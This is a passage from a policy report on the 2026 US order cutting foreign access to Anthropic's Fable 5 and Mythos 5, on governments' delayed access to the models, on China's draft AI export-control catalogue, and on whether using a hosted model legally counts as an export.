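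The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did get access, but slowly. Anthropic offered it in late May. In early June the two sides had still not agreed on terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return, although some reports treated the offer as a finished deal. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency would not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

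Three Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked Anthropic for access to Mythos in April to test their own systems. One97's founder said Anthropic asked him what his company would do with it, according to Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*. It is unclear whether any of the three got access.

Indian officials also sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 7 June that several government agencies were understood to have received access. Five weeks later, India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026). The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports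 that by October CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, had access but was running only small tests because it did not want to expose sensitive government data on servers it does not control.

Government agencies did better than companies but still waited months. It is unclear how much of the delay the US government caused. Bailey blamed the US administration, and Anthropic told Reuters in July that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States while coordinating with the US government on the rest. But ENISA's talks, which were partly about the type and scope of its access, continued for ten weeks after Lutnick lifted the order. Anthropic would probably have moved cautiously abroad even without government pressure.

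### Why going without is a risk

A bank wants to finish its repairs before attackers have a model as good as Mythos. Suppose attackers get a comparable model *m* months after Anthropic's launch, a bank gets access after *a* months, and its repairs take *r* months. The bank is then exposed for

*a* + *r* − *m*

months, or not at all if the result is negative. As an invented example, let attackers need six months and repairs take four. A New York bank with access from the start finishes two months early. A bank that waits five months, about as long as ENISA did, is exposed for three.

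Bailey added that an attack on one country's banks would spread to other countries. He argued in July that no country can isolate itself from systems that cross borders. In a letter to G20 finance ministers, he called for support for safe and responsible model releases "on a global basis", according to Mint's *AI cyber risk is biggest immediate threat to global financial system*. He has since asked for access to the newest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

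One reply is that a fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it. Many of Glasswing's new partners in June were companies and non-profits that maintain software others rely on, so Anthropic had already acted on this idea. Such fixes help less with programs a bank wrote itself, or with mistakes in how it set up its systems, which nobody else will look for. They also do little for an institution that is slow to install updates, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was.

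Officials could also reply that every new user is another way for the model to leak, and that some unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos Preview. But a large bank in Frankfurt is not obviously more likely to have its password stolen than one in New York. It makes more sense to rank applicants by how well they protect the model and how much damage an attack on them would do than by nationality. American customers would still get many of the first places, but a British clearing bank would presumably rank above many of the American companies that already have access.

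### Reactions to the cut-off

The June order drew much louder complaints than the wait for Mythos, because people lost something they had been using. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology can lose it overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model, though Fable 5 had then been on sale for three days. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and urged the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

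The Canadian government had received access to Mythos earlier in June. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger and Soltys, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but he may still be right.

India's government wants assurances against abrupt cut-offs before it builds models such as Claude into its public digital systems. Krishnan sought those assurances in Washington on 25 June, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026). *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, an opinion article in Mint, objected that Indian institutions had to rearrange their work because of a government they do not answer to.

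Europeans had argued over a similar case a year earlier. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected from its services but said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving it. It remains unclear whether the company or the court closed the account. American sanctions did lead to a foreign official losing access to an American service, though claims that Microsoft shut down the court are wrong.

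### What has changed since June

Most of the European response so far consists of proposals. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister now running for president, suggested a "Buy European Tech Act" and supporting European technology firms with more government contracts and priority access to low-carbon electricity, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Austrian politicians wrote to the EU proposing to offer Anthropic a new home, but Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, doubted that this was realistic. The Commission had published its own plans for technological sovereignty a week before the order, so they were not a response to it. Mistral, the French developer in which many politicians placed their hopes, was reportedly already in talks to raise €3 billion.

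Britain has taken one step with legal force, though it applies to cloud companies. In July the government announced that four American cloud providers would count as "critical" suppliers to the financial sector, which lets British financial regulators oversee them. Rohit Dhawan, a government adviser and the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested giving AI developers the same status. Regulators could then examine how well a developer copes with failures, but they could not overrule an American export order.

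Britain's finance ministry published a plan for AI in financial services the same week, and the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, called her approach a "serious plan for AI sovereignty". Her adviser Harriet Rees wanted British models and infrastructure, along with closer ties to AI companies in countries such as France and China. According to the law firm CMS, the plan is meant to get financial firms ready to expand their pilot projects. Expanding them will probably mean buying more American AI in the short run.

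Practical changes are harder to find. The clearest is at CERT-In, which set up a "war room" where AI models other than Mythos search software for flaws. Krishnan said in July that these substitutes offered an estimated 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. CERT-In built the war room to prepare for Mythos, but it could also serve as a fallback if Washington withdrew the model. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) writes in *Explained* that some companies switched to Chinese open-weight models during the shutdown.

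Other customers have moved closer to American suppliers. In September, Anthropic's India head said the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, was building its AI platform on Claude, according to The Tribune's *NPCI building AI platform on Claude to drive wider enterprise adoption* (2026). In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, CNRS, says most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty, though sovereignty worries them more than it used to.

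Some institutions now use more than one supplier. ENISA is testing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer with a second American supplier could have kept working in June, because the order applied only to Anthropic. A second American supplier would help much less in a dispute between the customer's country and the US government, because both suppliers could receive the same order.

### The cost of a weaker model

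Researchers who saw the order as a warning disagreed about whether Europe can build a replacement. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Mythos or Fable 5. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Mistral had fallen far behind over two years and that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity to catch up.

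Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States more than 75%. She proposes raising Europe's share to 20% within five years, which would take tens of gigawatts of new capacity. She accepts that European attempts at a frontier model may fail even with that capacity.

A model that trails the frontier is still valuable as a backup. A ministry that found 100 flaws a year with an American model might find 65 with a domestic one, roughly the ratio in Krishnan's estimate. If it used only the domestic model, it would miss 35 flaws a year. If it used the American model and switched to the domestic one during an 18-day cut-off, it would miss about two. Using the American model with a domestic backup would be better unless the cut-off lasted all year. This assumes that flaws turn up at a steady rate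 and that staff can switch at once, which they can do only if they have practised, as CERT-In's have.

This is a good argument for a country to have a domestic model, but not for making everyone use it. However, a developer can't survive on 18 days of sales a year, so it needs funding for the other 347. A government can subsidize the developer openly, or support it indirectly by requiring public bodies to buy its product, which leaves hospitals and ministries with a weaker tool.

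Open-weight models are a cheaper fallback, since another company or government has already paid to train them and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing them. A country that relies on this year's open model might not get a successor, and an old model quickly becomes less useful against attackers who have newer ones.

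The International Criminal Court faced an easier choice, because office software has close substitutes and Mythos does not. In October 2025, Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### Keeping the servers at home

Anthropic's customers in India can now use Claude on servers inside the country, through Amazon's cloud. The company's India head presented this as an answer to demands that data stay in India, and it is a reasonable one. But local servers do not protect customers from a US order to cut off access, because Anthropic and Amazon must both obey the Commerce Department wherever the servers are.

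A local host would help more if it were an Indian company with its own copy of the weights. The Indian government could then tell the company to keep the model running, though the company might fear American penalties. Anthropic would also have to trust the host with the weights, its most valuable property. It would probably be reluctant, since it hesitated for months over giving ENISA a login.

### Bargaining for a promise

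A government that can neither build a frontier model nor obtain a copy of one can still try to ensure that the United States would lose something by cutting off its access. Röttger suggested contracts for access tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Dada wants middle powers to bargain together, using their positions in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of chip-printing machines, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes much of the other chipmaking equipment.

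A contract with Anthropic alone would not be enough, because the company would have to break it if Commerce ordered it to. The promise has to come from the US government, as Krishnan recognised when he took his request to Washington. The response was vague. Krishnan said American officials had given him "an understanding of how the US looks at this particular issue", according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (ANI, 2026), while Under Secretary Jacob Helberg spoke of releasing models gradually to trusted partners. Two weeks after Lutnick lifted the order, Krishnan still described US export restrictions as a hurdle.

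American officials might not believe a Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines, because doing so would hurt one of the Netherlands' most important companies and slow the supply of chips that Europe also needs. Threats are more believable when a country can carry them out with little harm to itself, for example by choosing another supplier for the next government contract. That requires another supplier worth choosing, so even people who doubt that Europe can reach the frontier may want it to keep trying.

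## China's approach to exporting AI

During the June shutdown, some companies switched from Fable 5 to Chinese open-weight models. In October, the Chinese government proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of China's strongest models, though Chinese companies could still sell most AI services abroad without one.

China's commerce ministry justified the proposal mainly by citing the danger of misuse. Its spokesperson warned that hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. But protecting Chinese know-how seems to matter at least as much. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on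 national security".

Preventing misuse and protecting know-how call for different rules. An attacker can do harm using only a hosted model's answers, so a government worried about misuse would want to control hosted services too. If the main concern is losing know-how, a government can leave most hosted services alone, as the draft does, because a developer that sells only answers keeps its weights and training methods.

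### What Announcement 48 would add

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The government first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to the People's Daily article *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. In 2020 it added algorithms, after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business.

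A company can't export a prohibited technology at all. For a restricted one it needs a licence, and under existing regulations it must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before serious negotiations with the buyer begin. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, counts six of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted. According to another law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited entries cover:

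- AI tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to escape detection, if they can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- large models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law;
- high-performance AI agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure;
- accurate systems for detecting AI-generated media, where their purpose is to protect Chinese data that crosses the border.

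The restricted entries include the core technology of the largest and best models, some chip designs, and software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, such a model can need a licence even if the developer trains it in China and sends only the weights abroad.

The draft puts AI that finds software flaws on its restricted list and AI that writes malicious code on its prohibited list. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would probably do both. The draft separates the two categories by performance thresholds and by what the tool can attack, but an agent that finds a flaw in a power company's software may need only one more step to exploit it.

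### A duty that already applies

The additions to the catalogue are only a proposal, but the announcement also created a binding duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and exports already under way count too. Four kinds of event trigger the duty:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
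- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- changing the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China to someone abroad;
- anything else that the ministry specifies later.

The company must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) stresses that registration is a filing, not an approval.

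ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with such a duty, and thinks the Chinese government wants better information before it decides what to license. The Chinese government will learn who is sending which models where. The US government would find it hard to learn this about its own developers without asking them.

The ministry did not list publishing a model's weights as a trigger for registration. But an open licence lets foreigners use Chinese technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open publication. Developers seem to have reached the same conclusion, since the two known to have registered did so for open-weight models.

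### Manus and the sale of a company

The change-of-owner trigger resembles a case from earlier in the year involving Manus, an AI agent developed by the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment in the startup, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus in January, and in March authorities stopped two Manus founders from leaving the country. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. By then the sale had closed and Meta had built some of the technology into its own products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup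 Manus*. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and that it had to delete data some users had created since the purchase, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

A person familiar with the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that it mainly wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. The agency still got the sale undone, even though the founders and investors wanted to sell, Meta wanted to buy, and the company was formally outside China.

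Under the draft, the government would no longer need an investment review to stop such a sale. ChinaTalk thinks a comparable deal would require an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. Taking listed technology to Singapore would itself have been an export, though a startup might argue that its technology had already left, since the trigger refers to technology in China. The announcement does not define "actual controller", but a small foreign investment that leaves ownership and control unchanged does not trigger registration.

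### Three tests for a controlled model

Under the draft, exporting a large model's core technology would require a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranks in the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints saved during training, and methods for making training or use more efficient. The draft names no models (KSAT, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026).

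No Chinese model is known to meet the ministry's threshold for training compute. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training run at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. The ministry chose the same threshold as the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule.

On the same estimates, four models launched since mid-2024 have at least two trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu) have models of around one trillion, and their next models could reach two trillion. Alibaba has said it plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That article suggests that the size test applies only to models trained on important data, but Akin and National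 Law Review treat model size and training on important data as separate entries.

A model can be over one threshold and far below the other because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each fragment of text, or token. Training operations are roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. The last of the Alibaba models has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If it had trained on 35 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the total would be

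6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵.

If every parameter had been active, training on the same text would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. A test based only on training compute would therefore miss China's largest models, whose developers are short of chips and try to use less computing. The parameter test covers these models, but a developer can avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

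The remaining test, ranking, is the vaguest. A model could qualify by its overall performance, ability at a particular task, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and they often disagree. DeepSeek's models meet neither numerical test, but a high ranking for worldwide use might be enough to bring one under control. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) records that Moonshot claimed world-class results on several benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so that model could qualify twice.

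The ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, which leaves a gap. A new model whose developer publishes its weights on launch day has no usage figures and perhaps no public test results, so it may not be in any top ten yet. If the developer first offers it as a hosted service for three months, it may have risen in the rankings by the time the weights are ready for export.

### Selling answers and giving away weights

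China's Ministry of Commerce said that a way of selling AI abroad counts as an export if it moves restricted technology out of China, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A company that offers a restricted large model through an API, an app, a website or online software is not exporting the model. Neither is one that puts a "lightweight" version on a customer's device, though the ministry did not say how small that version has to be. The exemption is for restricted models, so it may not cover models on the prohibited list.

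Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as exporting it, even if users receive only answers. A Chinese developer that copied the weights to its own cloud in Singapore to give Indonesian customers faster replies would need a licence, though the ministry might grant one automatically. How another company's cloud would be treated is less certain. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud, and to do the same with a new model above the thresholds, it would have to put controlled weights on an American company's machines.

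The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source publication or academic papers. A foreign company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, and the developer can keep distributing the same files. The developer's unpublished training code and checkpoints remain controlled, since publishing weights reveals only part of how a model was made.

A new model does not count as "already public" when it is first released, however. The ministry proposes automatic licences for publishing restricted models openly, and says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they file. The ministries have not yet set the procedure or decided who is eligible, so the licence may be more than a formality. Licensing would also be officials' last chance to object, because nobody can recall published weights.

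Chinese AI companies win foreign users by giving model weights away. Customers can adapt a downloaded model and run it without sending data to China. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expected the wide adoption of such models to change which countries depend on whose technology. The developers give up revenue in return for users and reputation, but they save on computing because customers supply their own chips. A developer that can't buy enough advanced chips would struggle to host its models for the whole world. Hosted access would earn more per user and keep the technology in China, so it might suit both the state and a company's finances, but only if the company has enough computing capacity.

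### How much the companies influenced the draft

In July the ministry seemed to be considering a stricter approach. It had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights while still allowing them cloud access to Chinese models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UDN's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*. Some technology companies warned that strict controls could slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive.

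The October draft offers automatic licences for open publication, which is much closer to what the companies wanted. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that two lawyers quoted in a post by Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with state television, said the ministries had adopted several of the companies' suggestions since an earlier version. A state-affiliated outlet has reason to present the government as responsive, but the Financial Times' account of the July talks also suggests that it was.

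On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuantantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had completed registration, then published models openly and licensed them for use abroad. English-language reports, including The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), called this an approval. The Chinese wording, which ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reproduces, refers only to the completion of registration formalities.

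MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state-media post did not identify the models or the destination countries. Neither MiniMax nor DeepSeek had a model on ChinaTalk's list of models with more than two trillion parameters. They may have registered larger forthcoming models, expected their models to meet the ranking test, or registered as a precaution.

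MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17% on 23 October and Zhipu's more than 8%, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. The post had not mentioned any registration by Zhipu, so the rise in Zhipu's shares probably reflected investors' hopes that the government would keep allowing Chinese models abroad.

The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish quickly. A company with a three-trillion-parameter model almost ready could publish it before the catalogue becomes final and never need a licence for those weights. It would still have to register, the model might be less polished than if it had waited a few months, and its next model would need a licence anyway. ChinaTalk expects some companies to rush out models for this reason. If they do, the draft would temporarily increase the amount of Chinese technology available to foreigners.

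### Still a draft in December

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the additions a proposal, though the firm may have written it earlier.

Companies may wait a long time for the new rules. *因时而变* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ministry asked for comments on an earlier revision in late 2022 and published the final version on 21 December 2023, after removing some entries and narrowing others in response to industry. That version took effect the same day, so a developer hoping to publish before the new rules apply can't count on any warning.

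### What each country controls

The US order of June and the Chinese draft of October both use export law and cite national security, but they control different things.

| | US order of 12 June | Chinese draft of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Core technology of any model that meets one of three tests, plus other listed AI technologies |
| Event that needs a licence | Supplying the models to any foreign destination, or to a foreign person anywhere | Moving restricted technology out of China |
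| Hosted access from the home country | Treated as covered, so Anthropic shut it down | Exempt for restricted large models |
| Friendly countries | No exception | No country exempt, but easier exports promised for joint work within the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Legal force | Binding at once, lifted after 18 days | Proposal, with a registration duty already binding |

A Canadian nurse in Texas lost access to Fable 5 because of her nationality. The Chinese draft would not affect her if she moved to Shanghai and used Kimi K3 there, because no technology would leave China. The engineer in Nairobi also lost access to Fable 5. Under the Chinese draft, she could keep using a restricted model through an app. The draft would affect her only if she wanted to run the next Kimi model on her own machines and Moonshot failed to get a licence to publish it.

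An attacker could use the same app as the engineer. The June order tried to keep foreign attackers from getting a model's answers, whereas the main Chinese rules on large models would stop a foreign rival from obtaining the model itself. Other Chinese laws, including personal data and cybersecurity laws, still apply to hosted services, and the government could presumably order a Chinese company to stop serving foreigners.

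Yuyuantantian contrasted the draft with what it called American technology blockades and said China was not following that path. The contrast is fair for hosted access in June. But China's proposal is stricter on model weights, which the US control list no longer has an entry for.

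## Is using a hosted model an export?

Under China's October draft, a developer that answers a foreigner's prompts from a server in China has not exported its model. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick applied the opposite view to Anthropic. If he was wrong, export law gave him no power to cut off Fable 5's foreign customers. Officials who want to control hosted models would then have to rely on voluntary compliance, restrict the chips that run the models, or get Congress to pass a new law.

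### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one section each of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The ECRA section, 50 U.S.C. 4817, lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies essential to national security. He can do so by "informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind. But the power covers only technologies identified through an interagency process, which the president leads with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would slow its spread, and how controls would affect American developers. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

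Nothing public shows that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through this process, and they had launched only three days earlier. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, and one of their 12 questions asked on what basis he could skip the process, if he had done so (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited subsection (b)(2)(B), but the notice requirement is in (a)(2). They asked for a reply by 26 June, and he relaxed the order that day.

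Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the letter needed no interagency review, but this does not fully answer them. S&P Global reports that he was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications. The ECRA section requires the agencies to work together earlier, when they decide which technologies to control. Commerce could argue that officials had already identified some broader class of AI technology, but public accounts of the letter mention no such finding.

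The EAR section is easier to use. Section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR. BIS has to find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran. It does not have to prove that anyone has diverted the item, and the item need not be on the control list. The section applies to the intelligence arms of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section.

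The essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. He also did not explain why that danger required a licence for the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. If the report is right, it fits section 744.22 much better than the Amazon jailbreak does, because the section is about who the user is rather than what a user could do with a jailbreak.

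The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with the word "specific". The government can cite the risk of diversion through friendly countries, and the section does cover military-intelligence users "wherever located". But on that reading, almost any online service could need a licence for all its foreign customers.

Section 744.22 also shows that Lutnick's invitation to apply for licences was of little use. It requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial, and applicants to supply everything they know about the military-intelligence user. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a Danish bank, it would have had no such information to give, and it should have expected a refusal unless BIS agreed to a more lenient policy.

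Both powers require an export. When an engineer in Nairobi sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets a reply, the thing Anthropic has sent or released could be the weights, the answer, or access to the model.

### The weights

Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit the weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. On this theory, Anthropic would need a licence to copy Fable 5 to a data centre in Frankfurt, or to let a French engineer in its San Francisco office work directly with the weights. It would not need one to respond to a customer's prompt, since the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein adds that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

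Even the French engineer is not a completely safe case for Commerce. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run. Weights are a little like object code, since a computer can run them but a person can't make much sense of them. However, BIS classed weights as technology when it put them on the control list in 2025, and it would presumably do so again.

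Lutnick's letter named the models instead of their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

### Each answer

Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could be the export. The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item they cover. If Fable 5 writes out the missing step for a controlled hacking tool, that answer may be technology, and Anthropic has released it to whoever asked. This is probably the government's best argument for restricting access by customers who never receive the weights.

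The legal argument supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. The engineer in Nairobi mostly asks for things like a spreadsheet formula, and no export rule covers those answers. To ban all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein calls this a factual question on which the two sides disagreed, so the legal argument depends on resolving the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was.

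The letter did not make the argument anyway. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick restricted the models, whose future answers did not yet exist, and that BIS itself has said potential access to technology is not a release.

Some answers would also fall outside the EAR, which do not cover published material. Anthropic says the flaws the jailbreak exposed were publicly known. If so, an answer that only described them would probably be exempt, though new code for exploiting them might not be.

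The exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might also protect a model's answers. The Harvard essay says that the EAR lack this limit, but the ECRA section that Lutnick cited bars the Secretary from using it to control anything IEEPA exempts. A court that accepted Fable 5's answers as informational materials could therefore have rejected his reliance on that section, though he could still have relied on the military-intelligence rule.

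### Access itself

According to Mayer Brown, the letter treated access through an API as a release of the model. This is the only theory that covers everyone Lutnick cut off, but it has the least support in the rules.

Releasing technology means revealing it. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights or source code, and the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such use as a release.

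BIS had also told companies the opposite in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years. BIS can change its position, but a private letter to one company is a strange way to announce a change.

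Commerce would most likely reply that distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so the answers do reveal the technology, a little at a time. The Harvard essay responds that skilled people can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That comparison helps a Brazilian using Fable 5 in Ohio more than it helps the engineer in Nairobi, because sending object code to Kenya is an ordinary export. Her better argument is that Anthropic sent her only text, not object code or weights.

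The exemption for published material is another problem for Commerce. If answering a customer counts as releasing the model, then Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. The EAR do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain, so Fable 5 would be exempt. Commerce would reply, correctly, that no customer can obtain Fable 5 or pass it on, but that comes close to admitting that customers never received the model. The exemption would not apply to Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

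BIS had moved in this direction before June. In 2025, Baker McKenzie reports, it warned that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and might need a licence. It invoked the part of the EAR that contains section 744.22. Cloud companies had some notice, then, that remote access could fall under export controls, but the warning was about access to chips by customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

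Rozenshtein is the best-known academic to have called the government's authority plausible. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and assumed officials were mainly targeting dangerous answers. He too thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. The letter's wording made the government's case weaker than he supposed.

Other legal powers are no better suited to restricting hosted models. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so American law can restrict a service. But those sanctions rest on IEEPA, which exempts informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of its list, with technical thresholds that every developer could check. This would settle which models are controlled,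 but BIS would still have to explain why Anthropic becomes an exporter when a customer sends a prompt.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the customer with employees in Canada, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that ground lost to competitors during the suspension "cannot be regained after the fact".

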